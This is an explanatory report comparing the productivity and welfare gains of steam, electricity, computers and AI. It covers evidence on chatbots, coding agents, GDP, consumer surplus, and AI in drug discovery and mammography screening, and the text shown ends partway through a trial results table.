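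Electric motors were good enough for many factories by the late 1880s, but the factories were laid out for steam power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how they worked. A single steam engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and a broken shaft could stop work in a whole room.

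The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but fuel was typically only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving hardly mattered. In the 1890s some manufacturers began using "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft that drove a group of machines. They could then switch off one department while the others kept working.

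The largest gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. Without overhead shafts, they could install cranes and skylights and put up lighter buildings. Some reported 20 to 30% more output from the same machines, workers and floor space. These reports came largely from enthusiasts speaking at engineering meetings, so they probably describe the more successful cases.

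Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. One shoe factory in Maine drove its machines from ceiling shafts until 1962. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reports that only 3% of homes had electric light at the turn of the century. David and Wright attribute the delay in factories mainly to old plants that still worked well enough that replacing them was unprofitable. Cheap power from large utilities also became common only after about 1914, and toolmakers had to redesign their machines to take a motor.

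Electricity's gains were large when they arrived. After growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. It accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electricity was probably only part of that cause. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, rose to 50 to 70% above their level of a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to raise output per worker at the same time as electricity gave them a way to do it.

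Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern of early disappointment and later gain the productivity J-curve. As Wladawsky-Berger (2019) recounts, they argue that a general-purpose technology requires firms to rethink how they organise production and to make large investments, many of which statisticians don't measure. Suppose a firm with 100 workers sells $10 million of goods a year. It moves ten workers off production to redesign its operations around a new technology, and sales fall to $9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten workers are creating something valuable. When the redesign takes effect and all 100 return to production, sales rise to $12 million and measured productivity rises by a third.

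Weak productivity figures in a technology's early years are therefore poor evidence that it is useless, but they are also no evidence that productivity will surge later, since a technology that never repaid the investment would produce the same weak figures at first.

Computers spread through the economy faster than steam or electricity. The microchip appeared in 1959, and by 1974–1995 computers were adding more to growth than steam ever had. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, infers that societies have become better at using new technologies, and expects AI to have its effect sooner than earlier technologies did. But three cases are too few to establish a trend, and much of the computer's faster spread was due to an exceptionally steep fall in the price of computing.

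### What income figures miss

Higher output per worker doesn't always mean better lives for workers. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who found that British real wages stagnated in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution even as output per worker rose. Wages caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century, and hand-loom weavers, whose trade the power loom destroyed, fell into poverty. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues against treating this period as a model of how a general-purpose technology can harm living standards. Steam was probably not the main reason wages stagnated before 1830. It still supplied less than half of Britain's power then, and the famous early textile machines were designed for other power sources.

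Income figures can also understate the gains. William Nordhaus showed this in 1996 by working out the price of light instead of the price of candles, lamps and fuel. His unit was 1,000 lumen-hours, about as much light as an old 100-watt bulb gives in 40 minutes. In 1800, when people burned tallow candles, an average worker had to work more than five hours to buy that much light. By 1992, with a compact fluorescent bulb, it took less than half a second. Conventional price indices missed almost all of this fall in price, because statisticians followed the price of each product while it was on sale but largely ignored the saving when people switched from one kind of lamp to another.

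Cheaper light has improved people's lives since 1800 by far less than the factor of tens of thousands in Nordhaus's figures, because the first lamp that lets a family read after dark is worth far more to them than the twentieth. Gas and kerosene lamps had already made light much cheaper before electric bulbs became common, so electricity accounts for only part of the gain. But price indices for other new products contain errors similar to those for light, so official figures probably understate how much real incomes have risen.

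Health gains are even harder to see in national income. Steam engines, and later electric motors, pumped water through the filters and pipes of growing cities. David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that filtering and chlorinating water accounted for nearly half of the fall in mortality in major American cities in the early twentieth century, and for about three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality. Using data from 25 cities, Mark Anderson, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees later found that filtration reduced infant mortality by only about a tenth, and that no public health measure they studied explained much of the overall decline. Whichever estimates are used, only part of the gain can be credited to pumps, because cities also needed to know that germs in water cause disease. National income also leaves out the deaths from coal smoke in industrial cities, which count against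 these gains.

The table below dates each technology from the version that made wide use practical. Railways have their own row, but their contribution is also included in the figure for steam.

| Technology | Date of invention | Time to wide use | Peak yearly contribution to growth of output per worker | Main non-market gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1769 (Watt's patent) | about 60 years to match water power in Britain | 0.38 points (Britain, 1850–1870) | pumped water for cities |
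| Railways | 1830 (first major British line) | just over 20 years to build Britain's main routes | 0.26 points (Britain, 1850–1870) | faster travel |
| Electricity | 1882 (first sales of power in the US) | just under 40 years to drive half of US factory machinery | 0.37 points with spillovers; 0.98 in an older estimate (US, 1919–1929) | cheap, clean light |
| Computers | 1959 (microchip) | about 40 years to reach half of US homes | 1.50 points (US, 1995–2004) | free information and communication |

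## What general-purpose AI has delivered so far

General-purpose AI became a mass product when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. After four years, there is good evidence that its users finish many tasks faster. Economists have had more trouble finding the gains in finished products and national income, and consumers get much of the benefit without paying for it.

### Faster work on single tasks

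Early trials tested chatbots on short tasks. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing assignments such as press releases and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders gave their work higher marks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant. Agents who had it resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and beginners improved the most. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI helped management consultants on most tasks. But on one task chosen to be beyond the AI's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

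The models in these studies were far weaker than today's. Newer evidence comes mostly from programmers, who adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

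AI probably caused only part of that doubling. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. They estimated that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. Starting to use AI added only about 12%, and the rest came as people used it more. Two other methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%. Those estimates are too imprecise to rule out no gain, though both methods tend to understate an effect that grows with use. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so heavy users may have been people whose output was rising anyway.

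Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable to AI, since engineers had no limit on what they could spend on it. Even there, AI raised output by 44% in software begun since 2022 but by only about 12% in older software. In a randomised trial in 2025, experienced programmers working on open-source software were 19% slower with AI. They used the tools of early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents.

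### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain reaches finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with someone equally active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

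| Measure of output | Level with all the AI tools (without = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, thus rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. After someone writes code, people still have to check it, combine it with other code and decide when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues model each of these stages with a formula in which code and human work are poor substitutes. A simple version with one stage, where *X* is the amount of code and *H* is the human work that turns it into software, is

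output = (½ X^(−3) + ½ H^(−3))^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, 0.25, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The equal weights are only for illustration. If *X* rises 2.8-fold while *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited code, the total rise would be only 26%, because human work has become the bottleneck, a slow but necessary step that limits the gain from speeding up the others.

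The company that He and colleagues studied ran into this bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, which is a crude measure but suggests that quality held up. If AI can take over checking code as well as writing it, finished output could rise much faster than it has so far.

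More software doesn't necessarily mean more benefit to users. Demirer and colleagues found that developers had released more new apps since mid-2025, with a sharp rise on Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of the four marketplaces they examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the gain.

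Around 80% of the 6,000 or so firms that Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed in four rich countries reported that AI had made no measurable difference to their employment or productivity over three years. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, thinks perhaps 10% of firms have learned to use AI well and gained a lot. Most have not seriously begun using it, and some have become less productive because their staff are still working out what to do with it (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*).

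### Productivity across the economy

Americans produced about 2% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity has grown about 2% a year since the end of 2019, up from roughly 1.5% a year in the period before that. How much of the faster growth AI caused is in dispute.

The timing suggests that something other than AI started the acceleration in productivity. According to EIG, an American think tank, it began while AI investment was still small, around the time the pandemic led more people to change jobs and start businesses. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also conclude that the causes probably predate generative AI, the kind that produces text, code and images, and that its effect on national productivity has been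 small so far. Stricter immigration policy may also have contributed by reducing the number of people working in low-productivity industries such as farming and construction. As The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* explains, such a shift raises average output per worker even if nobody produces more.

Output per hour can also rise because firms work their staff and equipment harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity that removes this effect. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that this measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. One year's figure is very uncertain, but it shows no sign of an AI boom.

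If AI were responsible, productivity should have grown faster in the industries that use it most. Some evidence supports this. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in that sector, which includes software publishing, has grown much faster than in the rest of the economy since generative AI arrived. But *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compared groups of industries by their exposure to AI and found that the gap between them had not clearly widened. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that industries that had adopted more AI grew faster, but that this explained little of the national pickup.

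Some economists see a larger effect. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that AI already has a material effect on official productivity figures. They attribute a large part of recent growth to software and research on software, which include much more than chatbots. The economist Alex Imas changed his mind after a large upward revision to the official data, and wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains were beginning to show. Furman, whose estimate lies in between, told Feng that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019.

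A rough calculation shows that half a point is plausible. Alexander Bick and colleagues found that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but during only 1 to 7% of all working hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, national output rises by about 0.25 to 1.75%. The true gain would be smaller where other steps hold up the work or people don't use the time they save to produce more.

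### How much of recent growth is data-centre construction

AI has also raised national income simply because companies are spending so much on it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman estimated that this investment had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Roughly three-quarters of the additional spending went on imports, which add to other countries' output. The boom also came with a rise in share prices, which made people feel richer and spend more. Including this effect, the estimated increase in GDP is about 0.6%.

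The share of growth that comes from this spending varies from quarter to quarter. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and AI spending contributed about 0.73 points of that after subtracting 0.45 points for imported computer parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), citing Soto and colleagues. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that AI investment and AI-related imports were about equal in the third quarter, so they roughly cancelled out in GDP. The estimates differ partly because Soto and colleagues also count power stations and data-centre buildings.

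Construction spending is a poor measure of what AI has done for people. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later benefits from the AI it runs. It also uses money and workers that other industries want. House building fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, by the first official estimate, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes the fall to competition from data centres.

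Slowing AI might end the boom. If construction stopped and the gains in share prices vanished, Furman's simulation implies that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter of a point in the year after. He stresses that this estimate comes from a single model. The loss would be noticeable but far smaller than in a recession.

### What people would accept to give up AI

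Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson's first estimate of the consumer surplus from chatbots was $97 billion for Americans in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in revenue for the main AI companies, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). National income doesn't include most of this surplus.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, explain the method. They ask users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a sum of money, which the survey picks at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Few people accept $1 and many accept $500. From the answers they draw a curve showing what share of users would keep AI at each price, and the area under it gives the average sum that users would need. Then

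yearly surplus = average monthly sum × number of users × 12.

In March 2026, the average American user valued generative AI at $124.50 a month. With about 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year. *What is generative AI worth?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, puts the annual total at $183 billion by July, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The July total is equivalent to about 0.5% of American GDP.

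Users differ enormously from the average in how much they value AI. In March, half of them would have given it up for a month for about $11. If everyone valued it at that amount, the surplus would be only $16 billion a year. Most of the total comes from a minority who value AI highly, including the 12% who refused even $500. When Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers asked similar questions in 2017, the median American wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. People would probably want more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month, but the gap between AI and search engines is still very wide.

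The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Nobody in the survey loses access, and people often answer differently when nothing is at stake. People who take part in online surveys may also like AI more than others. On the other hand, the calculation treats anyone who refuses $500 as if they would accept exactly $500, and it leaves out AI that works inside other products. About half the respondents use AI for work, so some of the value they report also shows up in productivity.

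These figures measure the loss if AI disappeared, whereas pacing or a pause would only delay improvements. Between March and July 2026, companies kept releasing better models, but the average value per user fell slightly. The surplus grew only because more people used AI. Four months of survey data are limited evidence, but they suggest most consumers would have lost little if that spring's new models had come later.

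### Italy's ban and service outages

In a few cases, people have lost access to a general-purpose AI system. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. In their first study, of about 8,000 GitHub users, Italian output fell by around half over the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban and then recovered. More Italians also began using tools that hide a person's location online, so many probably got round the ban. In a later study of more than 36,000 users, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less routine work done.

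Investors took the ban more seriously. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. Four weeks without a chatbot could hardly have reduced profits that much, so investors may have feared that the ban would last or that stricter rules would follow.

Outages are shorter, usually a few hours, and nobody has time to prepare for them. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that investors traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies with recent news. This suggests some traders were using ChatGPT to interpret the news and had no quick substitute. The drop in trading doesn't show that they lost money, because many small investors do better when they trade less.

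Most of this evidence comes from a time when ChatGPT was new and much weaker. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI helped write about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, and a month without it would now be far more disruptive. Users also have more alternatives. The average person in the March 2026 survey used 2.6 AI products, so losing one might matter less than losing ChatGPT did in 2023, but a ban on all of them would matter more.

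### Costs to learning and to other people

Some of the clearest costs so far are in education, although the evidence is mixed. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported results in 2026:

- Google DeepMind tested Google's Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone, where teachers led the sessions. After eight weeks, maths scores were 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained most.
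- Oreopoulos and Low tested the learning website Khan Academy in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils made small gains, which were much the same with or without its AI tutor, and they seldom used the tutor.
- Liu and colleagues worked with 30 instructors at an American university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other classes in the same course, enough to take an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

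The trials differed in pupils' ages, subjects and software, so they don't show why the results diverged. Children with little other help may benefit more from a tutor, and close supervision may stop them from letting the tutor do their work. Google also had an interest in its own product's success.

Programmers can lose skills in a similar way. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin at Anthropic asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those who used AI scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who didn't. Scientific American reports that engineers also end up helping to fix software that colleagues built with AI but can't finish, and that poor AI-written submissions waste the time of people who run open-source projects. Studies that count only the AI user's own output miss the lost skills and the extra work for other people.

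Effects on jobs appear small so far. Carollo and colleagues describe the evidence as somewhat mixed, while Soto and colleagues point to early signs that firms are hiring fewer young workers, though not laying off more people. The construction boom has also raised the price of memory chips. Estimates of consumer surplus don't subtract any of this, nor the harm from criminals using AI or users relying on it too much. The net benefits are therefore smaller than the figures above suggest, but nobody has a good estimate of how much smaller.

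### AI beside steam, electricity and computers

The table compares AI with earlier technologies at about the same age and gives the earliest available estimate of what each added to growth. The AI figure is Furman's half a point spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared.

| Technology | Starting date | Use about four years later | Earliest estimate of contribution to yearly productivity growth |
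|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1769 (Watt's patent) | Watt had not yet sold an engine | 0.01 points (Britain, 1760–1800) |
| Electricity | 1882 (first sales of power in the US) | lighting in some city centres and wealthy homes | 0.10 points (US, 1899–1919) |
| Computers | 1959 (microchip) | microchips mainly in missiles and spacecraft | 0.77 points (US, 1974–1995) |
| General-purpose AI | 2022 (ChatGPT) | 56% of US adults under 65, by late 2025 | a little over 0.1 points (US, 2022–2026) |

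By these measures, AI is well ahead of where the earlier technologies were. It may already add as much to growth as electricity did two or three decades after companies began selling it. Goldman Sachs economists found that earlier productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, once half of businesses had adopted the technology (summarised in Cunningham 2025, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*). If AI followed that pattern, its boom would still be many years away.

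If all generative AI had arrived a year later, Americans would by now have lost about one year of benefits at the present level, calculated the same way as for the earlier technologies. That is around 0.5% of a year's output, plus consumer surplus worth about another 0.5%, with some overlap between the two. The comparable output losses were about 8% for electricity and 35% for computers, though these built up over four decades.

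The comparison has serious weaknesses. Watt improved on an engine that had been pumping water out of mines since 1712, and AI researchers had been working on neural networks, the basis of today's models, since the 1950s. Dating AI from ChatGPT therefore makes it look faster than an earlier starting date would. AI also spread quickly partly because people already owned phones and computers. Statisticians count the chips in data centres as computers, so AI and computers overlap in the accounts.

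The measures of use also differ. Someone who asks a chatbot one question counts as an AI user, while the historical figures for factory electricity measure the share of machine power it supplied. The closest comparable figure for AI is the share of working hours spent using it, which is 1 to 7%. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1899, when electricity had been on sale for 17 years. AI's lead over electricity is much smaller by this measure than by the number of people who have tried it.

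AI is also changing faster than economists can study it. Soto and colleagues cite evidence that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every several months, so even the study by He and colleagues, which ended in April 2026, describes tools that are already old. Some of the most important benefits may not appear in any of these figures yet. Fortune (2025) describes a paper in which Martin Baily and colleagues ask whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity once, as people adopted it, while the dynamo kept prompting further inventions. The microscope let scientists see things they could not see before, and such a tool may add very little to national income until someone turns the discoveries into medicines or products.

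## What narrow AI has delivered in protein folding, drug discovery and medical imaging

Biologists and radiologists were using narrow AI before ChatGPT appeared, and researchers have tested some of these tools on tens of thousands of patients. But the tools improve health only when a predicted protein shape leads to a drug, or a suspicious spot on an X-ray leads to earlier treatment. The table shows how far each application had come by late 2026.

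| Application | Furthest result so far | Benefit to people |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein structures | faster laboratory research | none measured directly |
| AI-designed drug for lung scarring | promising trial in 71 patients | not yet established |
| Psoriasis pill designed partly with AI | success in large trials | clearer skin, but only for trial patients so far |
| Old arthritis drug that an AI company proposed for Covid-19 | fewer deaths in a large trial | established, though AI's share of the credit is uncertain |
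| Reading mammograms | more cancers found with less work | effect on deaths unknown |
| Warnings from heart traces | fewer deaths in one trial | established in one hospital system |
| Monsoon forecasts in India | farmers changed their planting | effect on incomes not measured |

### What AlphaFold predicts

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, folded into a shape that determines what it can attach to. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene, but working out the shape takes difficult experiments with X-rays or electron microscopes. Getting a handful of proteins to stay isolated long enough to image can take a doctoral student most of their twenties, according to Transformer, a publication about AI.

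AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. It first compares the protein with related proteins from other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. A neural network combines these clues with patterns from known structures to predict the position of every atom. It also gives each part of the chain a confidence score from 0 to 100.

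DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists have been filling since 1971. The archive held about 170,000 structures by 2020, when AlphaFold 2 entered an international contest to predict protein structures that biologists had worked out but not yet published. Its predictions were about as accurate as many experiments, with a median score of 92 out of 100.

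In July 2021 DeepMind released structures predicted by its AlphaFold system for nearly every human protein. Experiments had by then established the positions of 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and AlphaFold predicted the positions of 58% with confidence. Many of the remaining 42% lie in stretches that have no fixed shape. A year later DeepMind expanded its database of predictions to more than 200 million proteins, most of those known to science. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Google DeepMind says that more than three million researchers have used the system.

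In work supported by Google DeepMind, the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. This was partly because scientists need a rough model of a protein to make sense of their X-ray data, and AlphaFold gives them one. Clinical articles were also twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold as other work in structural biology.

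The 40% may overstate AlphaFold's effect, because the most productive laboratories may also have been the quickest to adopt it. The gain is also in only one step of biological research, and turning research cited in a clinical article into a treatment takes much more work.

### From a predicted structure to a drug

A protein's structure helps chemists find molecules that attach to it. In 2024 Jiankun Lyu and colleagues used computers to search for molecules that would fit two human proteins, once with AlphaFold's free predicted structures and once with experimental structures that had taken years of laboratory work. When they made and tested the best candidates from each search, about the same share worked, so for these two proteins the predicted structures were as useful as the experimental ones.

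AlphaFold's predictions are not always good enough for designing drugs. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared them with experimental data and found that about a tenth of the most confident ones contained serious errors, which made those parts useless for this purpose.

Even with a correct protein structure, most of the work of developing a drug remains. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to develop drugs, started with an AlphaFold structure of a protein linked to liver cancer. Within 30 days, and after making only seven compounds, it found a molecule that attached to the protein. The molecule attached weakly, but a second round of design produced one that attached more strongly. A drug must also survive digestion, reach the right organ and leave the rest of the body unharmed, and blocking the protein must actually slow the disease. AlphaFold helps little with that last requirement. Transformer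 argues that a perfect structure for every protein would bring researchers little closer to understanding why cancers spread.

### From target to approval

Drug development usually starts with a target, a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. If the molecule looks safe, the company begins trials in people. The table combines typical figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), with average costs from Santoro (2026). The Santoro article appeared in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school.

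| Stage | Participants | Duration | Average cost | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: is it safe? | 20–100 | several months | $4 million | about 70% |
| Phase 2: does it seem to work? | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | $13 million | about 33% |
| Phase 3: does it work better than the alternative? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | $20 million or more | 25–30% |

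Multiplying the three shares shows that only about 6% of drugs that enter human trials get through all of them. That is why a new drug costs roughly $2.6 billion on average, including the cost of failures.

AI has so far helped mostly before clinical trials begin. Insilico reports that it took about 18 months and $2.6 million to get from a target to a molecule ready for safety tests, work that traditionally took four to six years. Such timelines can exclude some of the work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, notes that critics of an earlier Insilico-led AI design project objected that its short timeline left out the time spent developing the model.

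### Success rates by trial phase

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) presented the first count of how AI-discovered molecules fared in trials. The success rate was 80 to 90% in phase 1, among about two dozen molecules, and about 40% in phase 2.

How much of an improvement this is depends on the baseline. Santoro puts the historical success rate in phase 1 at about 50%, while the FDA's figure is 70%. If nothing else changed, a rate of 85% would raise a drug's overall chance of approval by 70% from Santoro's baseline, but by only about 20% from the FDA's. For phase 2, Jayatunga and colleagues consider 40% similar to the historical average, whereas BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares it with an industry average of 29%.

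The phase 2 figure comes from only ten trials, four of which succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. It will take many more trials to find out whether AI is choosing better targets or only better molecules.

Santoro thinks AI's contribution to drug discovery is mostly better molecules. Chemists understand their field well and have plenty of data, so AI can learn to design a stable molecule that the body tolerates. Nobody understands most diseases that well. A drug that attaches perfectly to its target still fails if the target has little to do with the disease, and companies usually discover this in phase 2 or 3 trials. Recursion, a prominent AI drug company, dropped its leading drug in 2025 because early signs that it worked did not last.

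More evidence is coming. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 treatments developed with the help of AI that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed phase 1.

### Rentosertib for lung scarring

Insilico's rentosertib is the most advanced drug for which AI found both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but can't reverse it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI software identified a protein called TNIK as a likely cause of the scarring, and other AI software designed a molecule to block it. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people found the drug safe enough for further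 testing.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, then tested rentosertib in 71 patients for 12 weeks, giving 54 of them one of three doses and 17 a placebo. They were mainly checking safety, but they also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. On average, this rose by 98 ml on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo. Patients with this disease normally lose around 200 ml a year without treatment, so a gain of that size would be valuable if it is real.

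The trial was too small to establish a benefit. The two groups differed by about 119 ml, but a rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. The dose that seemed to work best also had the most serious adverse events. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports them in 7 of 18 patients on that dose, compared with 3 of 17 on placebo, though the researchers attributed few of these events to the treatment. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

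A phase 3 trial that began in September 2026 is due to treat about 320 patients in China for a year. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company hopes for approval in September 2030, almost 11 years after it identified TNIK as a drug target. AI may have saved two and a half to four and a half years at the start, but the company's head, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that development after that moves at the same pace as for other drugs.

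### The drugs closest to approval

As of mid-November 2026, no regulator had approved a new drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The FDA doesn't record whether companies used AI, so this claim depends on what counts as an AI drug.

The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, Takeda's pill for psoriasis, a disease that causes itchy, scaly patches of skin. In a phase 3 trial with 606 adults, 36.5% of those who took it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those who took deucravacitinib, an existing pill (Campbell, 2026, *EADV 2026*). The FDA should decide whether to approve it by mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, 2026, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*).

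Nimbus discovered zasocitinib by using physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. If regulators approve it, many people will call it the first AI drug. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* already describes its design as "AI-driven", but Nimbus's head of research says that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The drug's target was well known, since deucravacitinib blocks the same protein. The trials are good evidence that these methods helped chemists make a better pill, but no evidence that AI can find new ways to treat disease.

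Generate Biomedicines' antibody for severe asthma, GB-0895, is in a similar position. The company used AI to make it attach more tightly to a known target and last longer in the body, so that patients would need an injection only every six months. It is testing the antibody in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each and should have results in late 2028 or early 2029.

AI may already have helped save lives by finding a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020 researchers at the London company BenevolentAI searched an AI-built database of drugs, genes and diseases for a drug that might treat Covid-19. They proposed baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis. In a British trial with 8,156 hospital patients, 12% of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who didn't. The FDA approved it for Covid-19 in 2022.

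Repurposing baricitinib was much quicker than developing a new drug because regulators had already approved it and doctors knew its side effects. But other teams were soon testing similar drugs against Covid-19, so someone would probably have tried baricitinib before long even without AI. The AI search may have saved only a few weeks or months, though even that mattered a great deal in a pandemic.

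### AI-supported mammography in Sweden and Germany

In many European countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace some of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the usual two readers. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, two read those that scored 10, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

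| MASAI result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

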